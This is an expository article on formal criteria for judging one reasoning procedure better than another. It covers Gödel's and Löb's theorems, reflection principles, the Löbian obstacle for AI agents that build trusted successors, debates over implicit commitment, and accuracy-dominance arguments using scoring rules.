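# Formal criteria for when one reasoning procedure is better than another

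## What is being compared, and the logic and probability it takes

Logicians, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several formal criteria for better reasoning, which are precise rules for ranking one reasoning procedure above another. A procedure may rank higher because it proves more truths, its probabilities lie closer to the truth, events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time, or it reaches its answers with less computation. A "reasoner" is any procedure that outputs proofs, probabilities or answers.

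The rules matter most to someone who must decide whether to rely on a reasoner but can't predict its conclusions or recheck each one. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, were in that position. According to *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016), they decided to run the machine without knowing its moves or Kasparov's replies. But they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, and from that they could conclude, in the abstract, that its moves would tend towards a win.

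*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an agent that builds a smarter successor. If the builder could work out what the successor would do in every scenario, the successor would not be smarter in any way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Reasoning that respects the principle judges a more capable reasoner by its general properties. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, announced in *New report* (2015). People do something similar with their own future selves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a driver who plans a route through a new city but leaves the individual steps for later.

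A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's move exactly by working through its computation on paper. They could in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. The principle makes most sense as a claim that the judge has no method of prediction that takes much less work than the computation itself.

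The judge in such a case is called the trustor, and the reasoner it judges is the trustee. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses these terms in a strict sense, where the trustor trusts the trustee when it would not prefer to modify the trustee, given the chance. The terms also cover the looser relation of relying on an adviser's answers.

### Four models of a reasoner

Mathematicians who compare reasoning procedures replace the reasoner with something simpler: a theory, a probability function, a sequence of forecasts, or a program with limited computing resources. Each model leaves something out, and the question of whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime shows what is lost. The number is not prime. Frank Nelson Cole presented its factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, in 1903.

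The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. The standard theory of arithmetic has always contained the sentence that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, because that follows from its axioms. This model represents neither the work Cole did to factor the number nor degrees of belief. A theory proves a sentence, refutes it, or does neither, and in the last case it doesn't indicate how likely the sentence is to be true.

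A probability function assigns every sentence or event a number between 0 and 1. These numbers can represent degrees of belief, but not the effort of working out what follows from what is already known. The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite in every logically possible world, so a function that obeys the usual laws of probability gives that sentence probability 1, in 1902 as much as in 1904. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a ball dropped into a box that holds a complicated Rube Goldberg machine. Standard probability theory allows doubt about which machine is in the box, but not about where the ball comes out once the machine is known, although a real reasoner could study the full blueprint and still be unable to say. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

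A sequence of forecasts is a record of numbers, each issued before its question has an answer. The record can show learning, such as a change from 0.1 for "composite" in 1900 to 0.99 in 1904. It does not include reasons, or numbers for questions that nobody asked.

The last model is a program together with a limit on its steps or memory. A program that tries the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on reaches the smaller factor at its 193,707,720th division. If it is limited to one million divisions, it stops without finding the factor. This model is the first to account explicitly for the steps or memory used, but it again leaves out confidence unless the programmer has the program print a probability. It also doesn't guarantee that an output is true.

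The models overlap, since a program can list the theorems of any theory whose axioms can be checked mechanically. The list may continue without end, and in general no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence will ever appear on it. A long search that fails to find a sentence therefore doesn't settle whether it is a theorem.

### What a criterion has to supply

A criterion needs a relation between two reasoners, "B is at least as good as A". The relation should be transitive, but it need not rank every pair. For example, a criterion that ranks theories by the set of truths they prove cannot rank two theories that each prove a truth the other does not. Logicians call such a relation a partial order. One can always rank the pair by counting or weighting the truths, but then one must justify the weights.

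A comparison must also specify the standpoint from which it is made. Suppose one forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.9. If it rains, the 0.9 forecast does better in the actual world, but nobody can know that until tomorrow. A stricter test requires one forecast to do better in all possible worlds, and neither passes, because the 0.7 forecast does better if the day is dry. A trustor who must choose today can rely only on their own probabilities. These standards can disagree even when everyone accepts the same measure of error.

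### Theories, truth and proof

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A mechanical procedure can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, and therefore whether a finite list of formulas is a proof. The notation T ⊢ A means that a proof of A exists in the system T, and T ⊬ A means that none does. The usual example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. As presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, PA has seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus a scheme that permits proof by induction for every formula of the language.

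Provability and truth are different properties. An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds in the standard model, which is the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ordinary addition and multiplication. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence A and its negation ¬A. Soundness implies consistency, since A and ¬A cannot both be true. But a consistent theory need not be sound, and the standard counterexample comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

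Gödel's idea was to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs become statements of arithmetic. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves A, and ⊥ for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses the consistency of T; its usual abbreviation is Con(T). The theorem, for any T whose axioms are mechanically recognisable and which contains a modest amount of arithmetic, is:

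> If T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).

No consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, though a different theory may well prove it consistent. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence in its favour, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including that one. The result also depends on how Con(T) is worded. J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial provability predicate that picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one whenever T is consistent, and T can prove the "consistency" sentence built from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, logicians have concluded from such cases that the theorem applies only to formulas that really express consistency.

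If PA is consistent, adding the axiom ¬Con(PA) to it gives a theory that is consistent but has a false axiom. The theory is consistent because PA does not prove Con(PA), and so cannot refute ¬Con(PA). The axiom is false because ¬Con(PA) means that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no natural number does. The theory therefore has only non-standard models, in which extra "infinite" elements come after all the ordinary numbers and one of them serves as the code for such a proof. A trustor who checked the theory only for consistency would find nothing wrong with it.

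Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, concerns the claim that a proof of A would guarantee A. For a sound theory every sentence □A → A is true. Löb asked when T can prove one:

> If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

So T proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it already proves A. The proof uses three facts about □ that hold for PA and stronger theories. If T proves A, then T proves □A. T also proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable, and that □A implies □□A.

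*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the following argument. Gödel's coding technique yields a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → A. From that equivalence and the facts about □, T proves □S → (□□S → □A), and since □S implies □□S, T proves □S → □A. By assumption T proves □A → A, so it also proves □S → A, which is equivalent to S. T therefore proves S, and so it proves □S. From □S and □S → A, T proves A.

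Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T), so by Löb's theorem, a theory T that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses how odd the general result is, given that everything PA proves is true of the numbers. Löb's theorem also creates a well-known obstacle for reasoners that try to endorse their own methods by proof.

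### Probability and two measures of error

For probability, a finite set of possible worlds is enough to start with, where each world settles every question of interest. A probability function p gives each world w a number p(w) ≥ 0, and these numbers sum to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of p(w) over the worlds where it happens. If a quantity X takes the value X(w) in world w, its expectation is the average of these values weighted by probability, E(X) = Σ p(w)·X(w).

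A scoring rule measures the error of a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, (x − v)², where x is the forecast probability of an event and v is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For several events, one adds or averages the squares. The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both rules. If the forecast probability of rain is 0.7 and it rains, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357. The rules differ most at the extremes, where a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of infinity.

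These rules let us compare the two weather forecasters numerically. The "expected" columns use a trustor's own probability of rain, which is 0.7.

| Forecast of rain | Brier, if rain | Brier, if dry | Brier, expected | Log, if rain | Log, if dry | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

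By the trustor's lights the bolder forecast is worse on both rules, even though it may turn out better tomorrow.

In that comparison, the trustor already knows the rival's number, which we should not assume under the Vingean principle. Suppose instead that the rival will look at a satellite picture and then announce either 0.9 or 0.1. The trustor gives these announcements probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and believes that rain follows an announcement of 0.9 nine times in ten and an announcement of 0.1 once in ten. The trustor's own probability of rain is still 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, but the rival's expected Brier score is now 0.09, against 0.21 for the trustor. So a trustor can reasonably prefer another's forecast before knowing what it will be, even while expecting to do better than a rival who fixed any different number in advance.

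The satellite picture is evidence about the world, which probability theory handles easily, but extra thinking is harder to handle. *Embedded Agency* points out that for a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally amounts to knowing which optimal policy that self will follow. A model that assumes logical omniscience therefore leaves out the gap in ability that made the Deep Blue case interesting.

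### Proof assistants

Sometimes checking a conclusion takes a trustor far less work than finding it. For example, anyone can check Cole's two factors by multiplying them by hand. Proof assistants extend this to mathematics in general. An untrusted source proposes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

In *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain how the widely used proof assistant of that name checks proofs. In Lean every proposition is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. The kernel checks that the term has the type, whether a mathematician, an automated search routine or a language model produced it. Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, and Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, can recheck its results. A user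 can also list the axioms behind any theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, and the list shows whether the prover used the placeholder "sorry" to fill a gap.

A checked theorem can cover outputs that nobody has looked at. One example in the notes is a tiny program that reads a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny", and returns a verdict. The theorem is that if "deny" occurs anywhere in the list, the verdict is "deny". A few lines of induction prove this for lists of every length, without running the program. This is abstract knowledge of a program's behaviour in the sense of Vingean reflection, though this program is so simple that its outputs are easy to predict anyway. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has to run a whole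 war and may invent strategies that no rule-writer foresaw.

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Freer and Subramanian call the risk that it doesn't "specification risk" and give an example from school calculus. Lean's library contains a lemma stating, without conditions, that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹. The square root has no derivative at x = 0, because its slope is infinite there. The lemma is still valid because the library's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists, and the right-hand side also equals 0 at that point. A separate lemma includes a condition under which the derivative exists, that x is not 0 or p is at least 1. Someone who read only the unconditional lemma could believe something false about square roots.

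Proofs about reasoners run the same risk. Suppose an engineer defines "better" as "answers more questions within the budget" and proves in Lean that a new program is better than the old one. The proof may be correct, but a program that prints "yes" to every question would also satisfy the definition, and only a person who reads the definition will notice this.

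## The view that a better reasoner is a stronger sound theory

If a reasoner is modelled as a theory, "better" can simply mean "proves more truths". Let T and T′ be two theories in the same language. T′ is better than T if:

> T′ proves everything T proves, T′ proves at least one sentence that T does not, and T′ is sound.

For example, PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom, written PA + Con(PA), is better than PA. It has every theorem of PA and, by Gödel's second theorem, at least one more. If PA is sound then Con(PA) is true, so the larger theory is sound as well.

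The best argument for this criterion is that replacing T with a better T′ never loses a truth or adds an error. Someone who makes the change does at least as well on every question, so they don't need to know which questions will come up or how much each one matters. The forecaster who moves from 0.7 to 0.9 for rain, by contrast, does worse if it stays dry. Every sound T whose axioms a program can recognise can also be improved, because T + Con(T) is better.

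### Climbing by reflection principles

Logicians have a standard series of truths that they add to a theory T. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) compares them as partial statements of T's soundness. The weakest is Con(T), which states that T is consistent. Local reflection, Rfn(T), is the collection of all sentences □A → A, each of which states that if T proves A, then A. Con(T) is the case where A is 0 = 1.

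Local reflection is strictly stronger than consistency. Its instance for the sentence ¬Con(T) is □¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T). Since Rfn(T) also yields Con(T), it implies that T does not prove ¬Con(T), which means that T + Con(T) is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency.

Uniform reflection, or RFN(T), adds the statement "for every number x, if T proves A(x), then A(x)" for each formula A(x) with a variable x. Over PA this is equivalent to the principle that if T proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, then A holds of every number. Suppose A(x) means "x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves each case by a calculation on one number, but it does not prove the generalisation, because that is Con(PA).

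A sound theory stays sound under these additions, because if everything T proves is true, then "if T proves A, then A" is true for every A. The extended theory can then be extended again in the same way. After all the finite stages T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one can combine their axioms into a single theory T_ω, add reflection for T_ω, and continue. The labels ω, ω + 1 and so on are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. Turing studied such sequences in his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998), he hoped they would overcome the incompleteness that Gödel had found.

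To write "T_ω is consistent" in arithmetic, one needs a program that lists the axioms of T_ω, so each ordinal has to come with a program that describes it, called a notation. One ordinal has many notations, and *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2025) emphasises that what the resulting theory proves depends on the notation as well as on the ordinal.

### Completeness without new knowledge

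A Π₁ sentence has the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for each number. An example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence, these sequences contain a theory that proves it at some notation for the ordinal ω + 1. This seems to mean that anyone could settle such questions by adding consistency statements for long enough.

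The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* explains why nobody can. A simplified version of its construction adds at most one axiom to PA. A program lists the axioms of PA and, as it runs, tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8, and so on. If it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. Let G be the theory with the listed axioms. PA proves that if G is consistent then Goldbach's conjecture is true, since a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom of G. So PA + Con(G) proves the conjecture in a few lines.

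If the conjecture is true, G has the same axioms as PA, and Con(G) seems to be only a statement of PA's consistency. But knowing that G is just PA requires knowing that the program never finds a counterexample, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Turing's proof puts a similar instruction into the notation for ω. The proof does not use the infinitely many consistency statements added before stage ω.

If the sentence is false, the supposed notation does not describe an ordinal, and the theory attached to it is inconsistent. No program can decide in general whether a notation is genuine. Anyone who wants to use "PA plus reflection up to this notation" as a better reasoner therefore has to establish that the notation is genuine, which can be as hard as answering the questions they wanted to use it for.

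Turing also hoped to reach true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y" by using local reflection. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that this fails. Each instance of local reflection has the form □A → A. If the theory proves A, the instance adds nothing. If it doesn't, then "the theory does not prove A" is a true Π₁ sentence, and the instance follows from it. So however far one iterates local reflection, every theorem follows from the starting theory together with the true Π₁ sentences, and these don't imply every true sentence of the form Turing hoped to reach.

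With uniform reflection, however, Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic appears at some notation. Pakhomov and colleagues give a short modern proof. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a computable ordering L such that φ is true exactly when L has no infinite descending sequence. Iterating uniform reflection along L gives a theory that proves induction along L, and φ follows. The theorem again gives no new knowledge, because knowing that L has no infinite descending sequence requires knowing φ. In the same paper, they show that for a true sentence with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all", an ordering of type ωⁿ + 1 is enough, and that in general a shorter one is not.

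Pakhomov and colleagues read Feferman's theorem as a negative result because it means that, if any notation is allowed, the number of reflection steps doesn't measure how strong a sentence is. The number is informative when only natural notations are used, as Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev did to measure the strength of theories. Halbach notes that, starting from PA, one can iterate reflection at least to every level below the ordinal ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^ω^ω and so on. PA proves the induction needed for each of those levels. Iterating further requires some other assurance that the ordering is sound to use.

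### The Löbian obstacle

So far the theories have been compared from outside both, but a reasoner that builds a successor has to compare them from within its own theory. Let □′A mean "T′ proves A", and say that T endorses T′ if T proves □′A → A for every sentence A. Suppose T endorses a theory T′ that proves everything T proves, and that both have recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems.

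1. T proves □′A → A for every sentence A, by assumption.
2. T′ proves everything T proves, so T′ also proves □′A → A for every A.
3. By Löb's theorem applied to T′, T′ proves every A. In particular, it proves 0 = 1.
4. That proof is a finite list of formulas which a calculation can check, so T proves □′(0 = 1).
5. T also proves □′(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, by assumption, and therefore T proves 0 = 1.

So T is inconsistent. The case where A is 0 = 1 is enough for the argument, so a consistent T can't even prove the consistency of a theory as strong as itself.

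A theory can endorse only theories weaker than itself. If T endorses T′ and T′ proves A, then T can prove □′A by checking the proof, and because it endorses T′, it can then prove A. T also proves Con(T′), which T′ does not prove if it is consistent. The criterion needs a trustor to recognise theories better than its own, but a sound theory endorses only worse ones. If each reasoner in a line had to endorse the next, every generation would prove less than the one before.

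Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. They considered an agent that takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with T′. It can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T′ proves that b is safe. But it also needs to infer from this that b really is safe, even when it hasn't foreseen b. If it knew b, it could look for its own proof, but the Vingean principle rules out doing the successor's work in this way.

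The problem also affects a reasoner that is only using a tool. Benja Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes an AI that reasons in PA and finds an automated theorem prover displaying a useful lemma. After establishing that the prover also uses PA, the AI can conclude that PA proves the lemma, but it cannot then use the lemma. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that such an agent apparently has to fetch the proof and check every line. That proof might be astronomically long even when there is a short proof that it exists.

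### Attempts to get round the obstacle

Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories, each weaker than the one before, in which every theory proves the next one sound. Each agent can therefore always build a successor that it trusts. This construction, which researchers called the waterfall, has two defects.

The practical problem is that an agent can postpone an action forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some time. It proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. The successor reasons in the same way, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. In the logical model they study, naive designs run into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle.

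The other defect is that the waterfall achieves trust between generations by using theories that are not sound, and so fail the criterion from the start. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models. Every theory in the sequence therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers. In the button story, each theory proves "someone presses the button on some day", although the agent waits on day 0, day 1 and every other ordinary day.

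Another design, called parametric polymorphism and later model polymorphism, avoids the postponement with a countdown. Its language contains a constant K, a finite number that the axioms leave unspecified. When a successor proves a sentence about K, the agent may conclude the same sentence about K − 1. Suppose the goal is to remain safe for K steps. If a successor that starts one step later proves that it will be safe for K steps, the agent can conclude that the successor will be safe for K − 1 steps, and adding the present step gives K. But according to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an account of a MIRI workshop, the agent trusts itself on only a subset of its goals. It can trust a copy's future decisions but not the copy's answer to the decision it faces now.

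Weaver proposes changing the rule for when the agent may act, without changing its beliefs. The agent may act on A if it has proved A, □A, □□A, or A preceded by any number of boxes. It never infers A from □A, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Weaver formalizes this by adding an "assertible" predicate to PA. Any system of this kind that is arithmetically sound effectively verifies its own soundness.

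The box-ignoring rule lets an agent that wrote "I have proved A" in a notebook a week ago act on A without finding the proof again. But *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* argues that the rule fails in the original case of a successor. The agent can prove that its successor will have found a proof of safety behind some number of boxes, but it can't tell how many, and the rule only works for a definite number. The rule can also be unsafe if the theory is unsound. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves □A for every A, so an agent that used this theory and ignored boxes could justify any action.

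A related suggestion is that an agent may believe its logic is sound without having that belief as an axiom. It is hard to say what such a belief does. If it changes which conclusions the agent draws or acts on, one can describe the agent by a larger theory or a new licence and ask whether the agent can extend the same trust to a successor with that larger theory. Adding "T is sound" as an axiom is harmless, but adding "T together with this axiom is sound" makes a theory of this kind inconsistent.

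Trust in copies can also fail for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a reliable predictor tells an agent that it is about to take action a. The agent reasons that it takes only safe actions, concludes that a is safe, and takes it. Nobody checked a, so it could have been any action. To answer this objection, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* now requires that the copy made its decision without imitating anyone, or that the chain of copies ends with one that decided this way.

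Critics have doubted whether this matters in practice. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without solving the Löbian obstacle. Programmers prove facts about programs every day, although no method can decide such facts for all programs. An agent could choose successors that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions, work out which regions the successor might move between, and check the whole resulting diagram. Some safe successors would fail the check, but the agent could do without them.

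Defenders reply that undecidability is not the obstacle, since an agent can prove many programs safe and does not need to accept every good one. They are concerned about successors that search for proofs and act on what they find, because the obvious argument for the safety of such a successor relies on the soundness of its theory. They also doubt that human judgement is reliable enough for an agent that might modify itself billions of times.

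The critics' point does limit the result. If a successor can calculate directly whether an action is safe, T can prove the calculation right without appealing to the soundness of T′. That covers a great deal of ordinary software, but not a successor that is useful because it finds justifications nobody anticipated. Fallenstein and Soares themselves think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but in the abstract that MIRI published in 2015, they defend proof as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. A reasoner that uses probabilities may have other ways to trust itself, and logical inductors are one attempt.

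### Whether accepting a theory commits one to more

Mathematicians who accept PA believe Con(PA) without a proof of it in PA. Many philosophers hold the implicit commitment thesis, which says that accepting a theory commits a person to its consistency and its reflection principles, even though these don't follow from its axioms. If the thesis is correct, a person who accepts T has good grounds to move to a theory that is better by the criterion, although T itself does not justify the move.

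In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) derive the commitment from two modest-looking principles. Under Invariance, if an efficient procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof in another, the first theory carries no commitments that the second lacks. Under the second principle, which they call Reflection, if a very weak arithmetic proves that A(0), A(1), A(2), … are all axioms of a theory, then someone who accepts the theory is committed to "A(x) for every x".

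For any particular numbers p and n, T proves "if p codes a T-proof of A(n), then A(n)". If p does code such a proof, then T proves A(n), and so proves the conditional. If it doesn't, T proves that by calculation, and the conditional follows trivially. Adding all these conditionals to the list of axioms therefore yields no new theorems, so by Invariance it adds no commitments. Once each conditional is an axiom, the second principle gives a commitment to the generalisation over all p and n, which is uniform reflection for A.

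Either principle alone can hold without leading beyond T, at least when a finite number of schemas generate the axioms. The two together add strength. Someone who rejects the conclusion can ask why accepting a short list of axioms should commit a person to a much longer list that they never considered.

*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) argues from certainty instead. You are mathematically certain of a sentence when you have no mathematical reason to doubt it. Suppose you are certain of the axioms of T but doubt some instance of □A → A. Then you must think it plausible that T proves A while A is false. But one of the axioms would then have to be false too, and you have no reason to think that any of them is, so you have no grounds for the doubt.

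Brauer requires that a person accept the axioms under a fixed description and be able to recognise them in the formal provability statement. This blocks the Goldbach trick, since a person who is certain of PA need not recognise G as PA. The argument covers only local reflection, and Brauer doubts that it extends to theories people believe with less than certainty. If ordinary justification worked in the same way, nobody could have a justified belief in an inconsistent theory, which seems too strong. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) makes the weaker claim that reflection can give a person warranted belief in a theory's consistency without justifying that belief. This claim covers more theories than Brauer's.

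Walter Dean objects that some people have principled reasons to stop at a particular theory. For example, the philosopher Daniel Isaacson holds that PA has a special status as the theory of what is evident from our grasp of the numbers alone. Someone who accepts PA for that reason has no similar reason to accept Con(PA). Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis, but defends a slightly weaker version. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, suggest that part of the commitment is the same for everyone who accepts a theory, and that the rest varies with their reasons for accepting it. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that people who use a theory merely as an instrument also take on commitments, though weaker ones.

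Halbach is more sceptical, and gives an example in which repeated reflection ends in contradiction. He starts with PA and adds a truth predicate that obeys natural rules, such as "a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are true". The resulting theory proves no new arithmetic and looks reasonable. He then repeatedly extends the theory by adding the statement "everything this theory proves is true". Every arithmetical sentence that a finite stage proves is true. But no interpretation of the truth predicate over the ordinary numbers satisfies all the finite stages together, and the next stage after all of them is inconsistent.

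The example shows that "this theory looks fine, so I may add that it is sound" is not a safe rule for all theories. It doesn't undermine reflection within the language of arithmetic, where every sentence has a fixed meaning and each step preserves truth. Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks people who accept reflection principles informally use a theory of truth to prove soundness, then forget that they added it. This diagnosis fits the formal results well, because the step from T to its soundness always relies on something that T does not prove, whether a theory of truth or a person's confidence in the axioms.

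### Limits of the ranking

Many pairs of theories are incomparable. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has basic axioms for addition and multiplication but no induction. Extending Q with an axiom stating that ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is consistent gives a new theory. If ZFC is consistent, this theory is sound and proves a truth that PA does not. But it lacks some of PA's theorems, because no finite list of true arithmetical axioms implies all of PA. So the criterion doesn't rank a reasoner that has one deep fact as an axiom but can't do induction against one that can do ordinary number theory.

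If both theories are sound, combining their axioms gives a theory that is sound and better than either. This only helps someone who knows that both are sound, because two consistent theories can contradict each other, as PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) do. Under this criterion, a theory that proves a thousand useful new truths and one obscure falsehood is not better than the old theory, so someone who would accept that exchange needs a different one.

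The criterion also doesn't account for how hard a theorem is to prove. ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, is a conservative extension of PA, meaning it proves no new sentences in the language of arithmetic. ACA₀ is therefore no better than PA by this criterion when only arithmetic is considered, even though some of its proofs are far shorter.

A deeper problem is that the criterion relies on soundness, which the theories it ranks cannot define. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Local and uniform reflection are therefore infinite collections of sentences, because the single sentence "everything T proves is true" requires a new truth predicate and axioms for it. With suitable axioms, one can prove PA sound by showing that its axioms are true and that each rule of inference preserves truth. But this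 proof uses a stronger theory, which anyone who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt.

Finally, the ranking ignores degrees of belief. Suppose two reasoners prove exactly the theorems of PA, but one assigns Con(PA) a probability of 0.99 and the other assigns it 0.01. If PA is consistent, the first is much closer to the truth, but the criterion ranks the two as equal.

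## The view that a better reasoner is closer to the truth in every case

Accuracy-first epistemology is a theory of good reasoning based on the idea that it is better to be closer to the truth. James Joyce began the programme in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew has developed it at length. They describe a reasoner by its credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 in a list of propositions. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, but Joyce and Pettigrew don't assume that a reasoner's credences are coherent.

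In each possible world the ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and a reasoner's inaccuracy is its distance from that ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the name veritism to the view that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value in credences. On this view coherence is worth having only if it makes credences more accurate. The criterion is:

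> B is better than A if B's credences are less inaccurate than A's in every possible world.

When this holds, B accuracy-dominates A. A trustor who knows this can switch from A to B without knowing which world is actual or relying on anyone's probabilities.

### What dominance rules out

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider two events where the first cannot happen without the second. Suppose a forecaster gives "it rains tomorrow morning" a credence of 0.95 and "it rains tomorrow" a credence of 0.55. These credences are incoherent, because rain tomorrow morning is also rain tomorrow.

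The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square, with the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Rain in the morning is the corner (1, 1), rain only later in the day is (0, 1), and a dry day is (0, 0). No possible world corresponds to the fourth corner, (1, 0). The coherent forecasts fill the triangle between the three possible corners, where the second credence is at least as high as the first. The forecaster's point lies outside this triangle, below its diagonal side. The forecast's Brier score, summed over both events, is the squared distance from this point to the corner for the actual world.

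The point of the triangle nearest to the forecast (0.95, 0.55) is (0.75, 0.75), which is on the diagonal. Moving the forecast there brings it closer to every corner, because the move is at a right angle to the diagonal and all three corners are on the diagonal or on its far side.

| World | Incoherent (0.95, 0.55) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) | Another coherent forecast (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
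| Rain in the morning | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Rain only later | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
| Dry | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.17 |

In the first and last worlds, the nearest point improves the score by 0.08. By Pythagoras's theorem, this equals the squared length of the step, because the corners for those worlds lie on the diagonal. The improvement is larger for the corner beyond the diagonal. The forecast in the last column also beats the incoherent one in every world, so an incoherent forecast can have many dominators.

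Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for the Brier score. Predd and colleagues prove it for every score that is additive, continuous and strictly proper. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for credence x in a truth, and s(0, x) the penalty for credence x in a falsehood. The score is additive if the total penalty is the sum over propositions, and continuous if small changes in x never make the penalty jump. It is strictly proper if, for every p, the expected penalty p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x) is lowest at x = p and nowhere else. Under the Brier score, someone whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. For any finite list of propositions, the theorem is:

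For every incoherent assignment of credences, some coherent assignment scores strictly better in every world. If an assignment is coherent, no other assignment scores at least as well in every world.

The proof generalises the picture of the triangle. Every score of this kind determines a strictly convex curve, φ(x) = −x·s(1, x) − (1 − x)·s(0, x). The proof replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap at the truth value v between this curve and its tangent at the forecast x. For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x, and the gap is (v − x)². As with squared distance, there is a nearest coherent point, and moving to it reduces the gap to every corner. Scores that can be infinite, such as the logarithmic one, need an additional argument.

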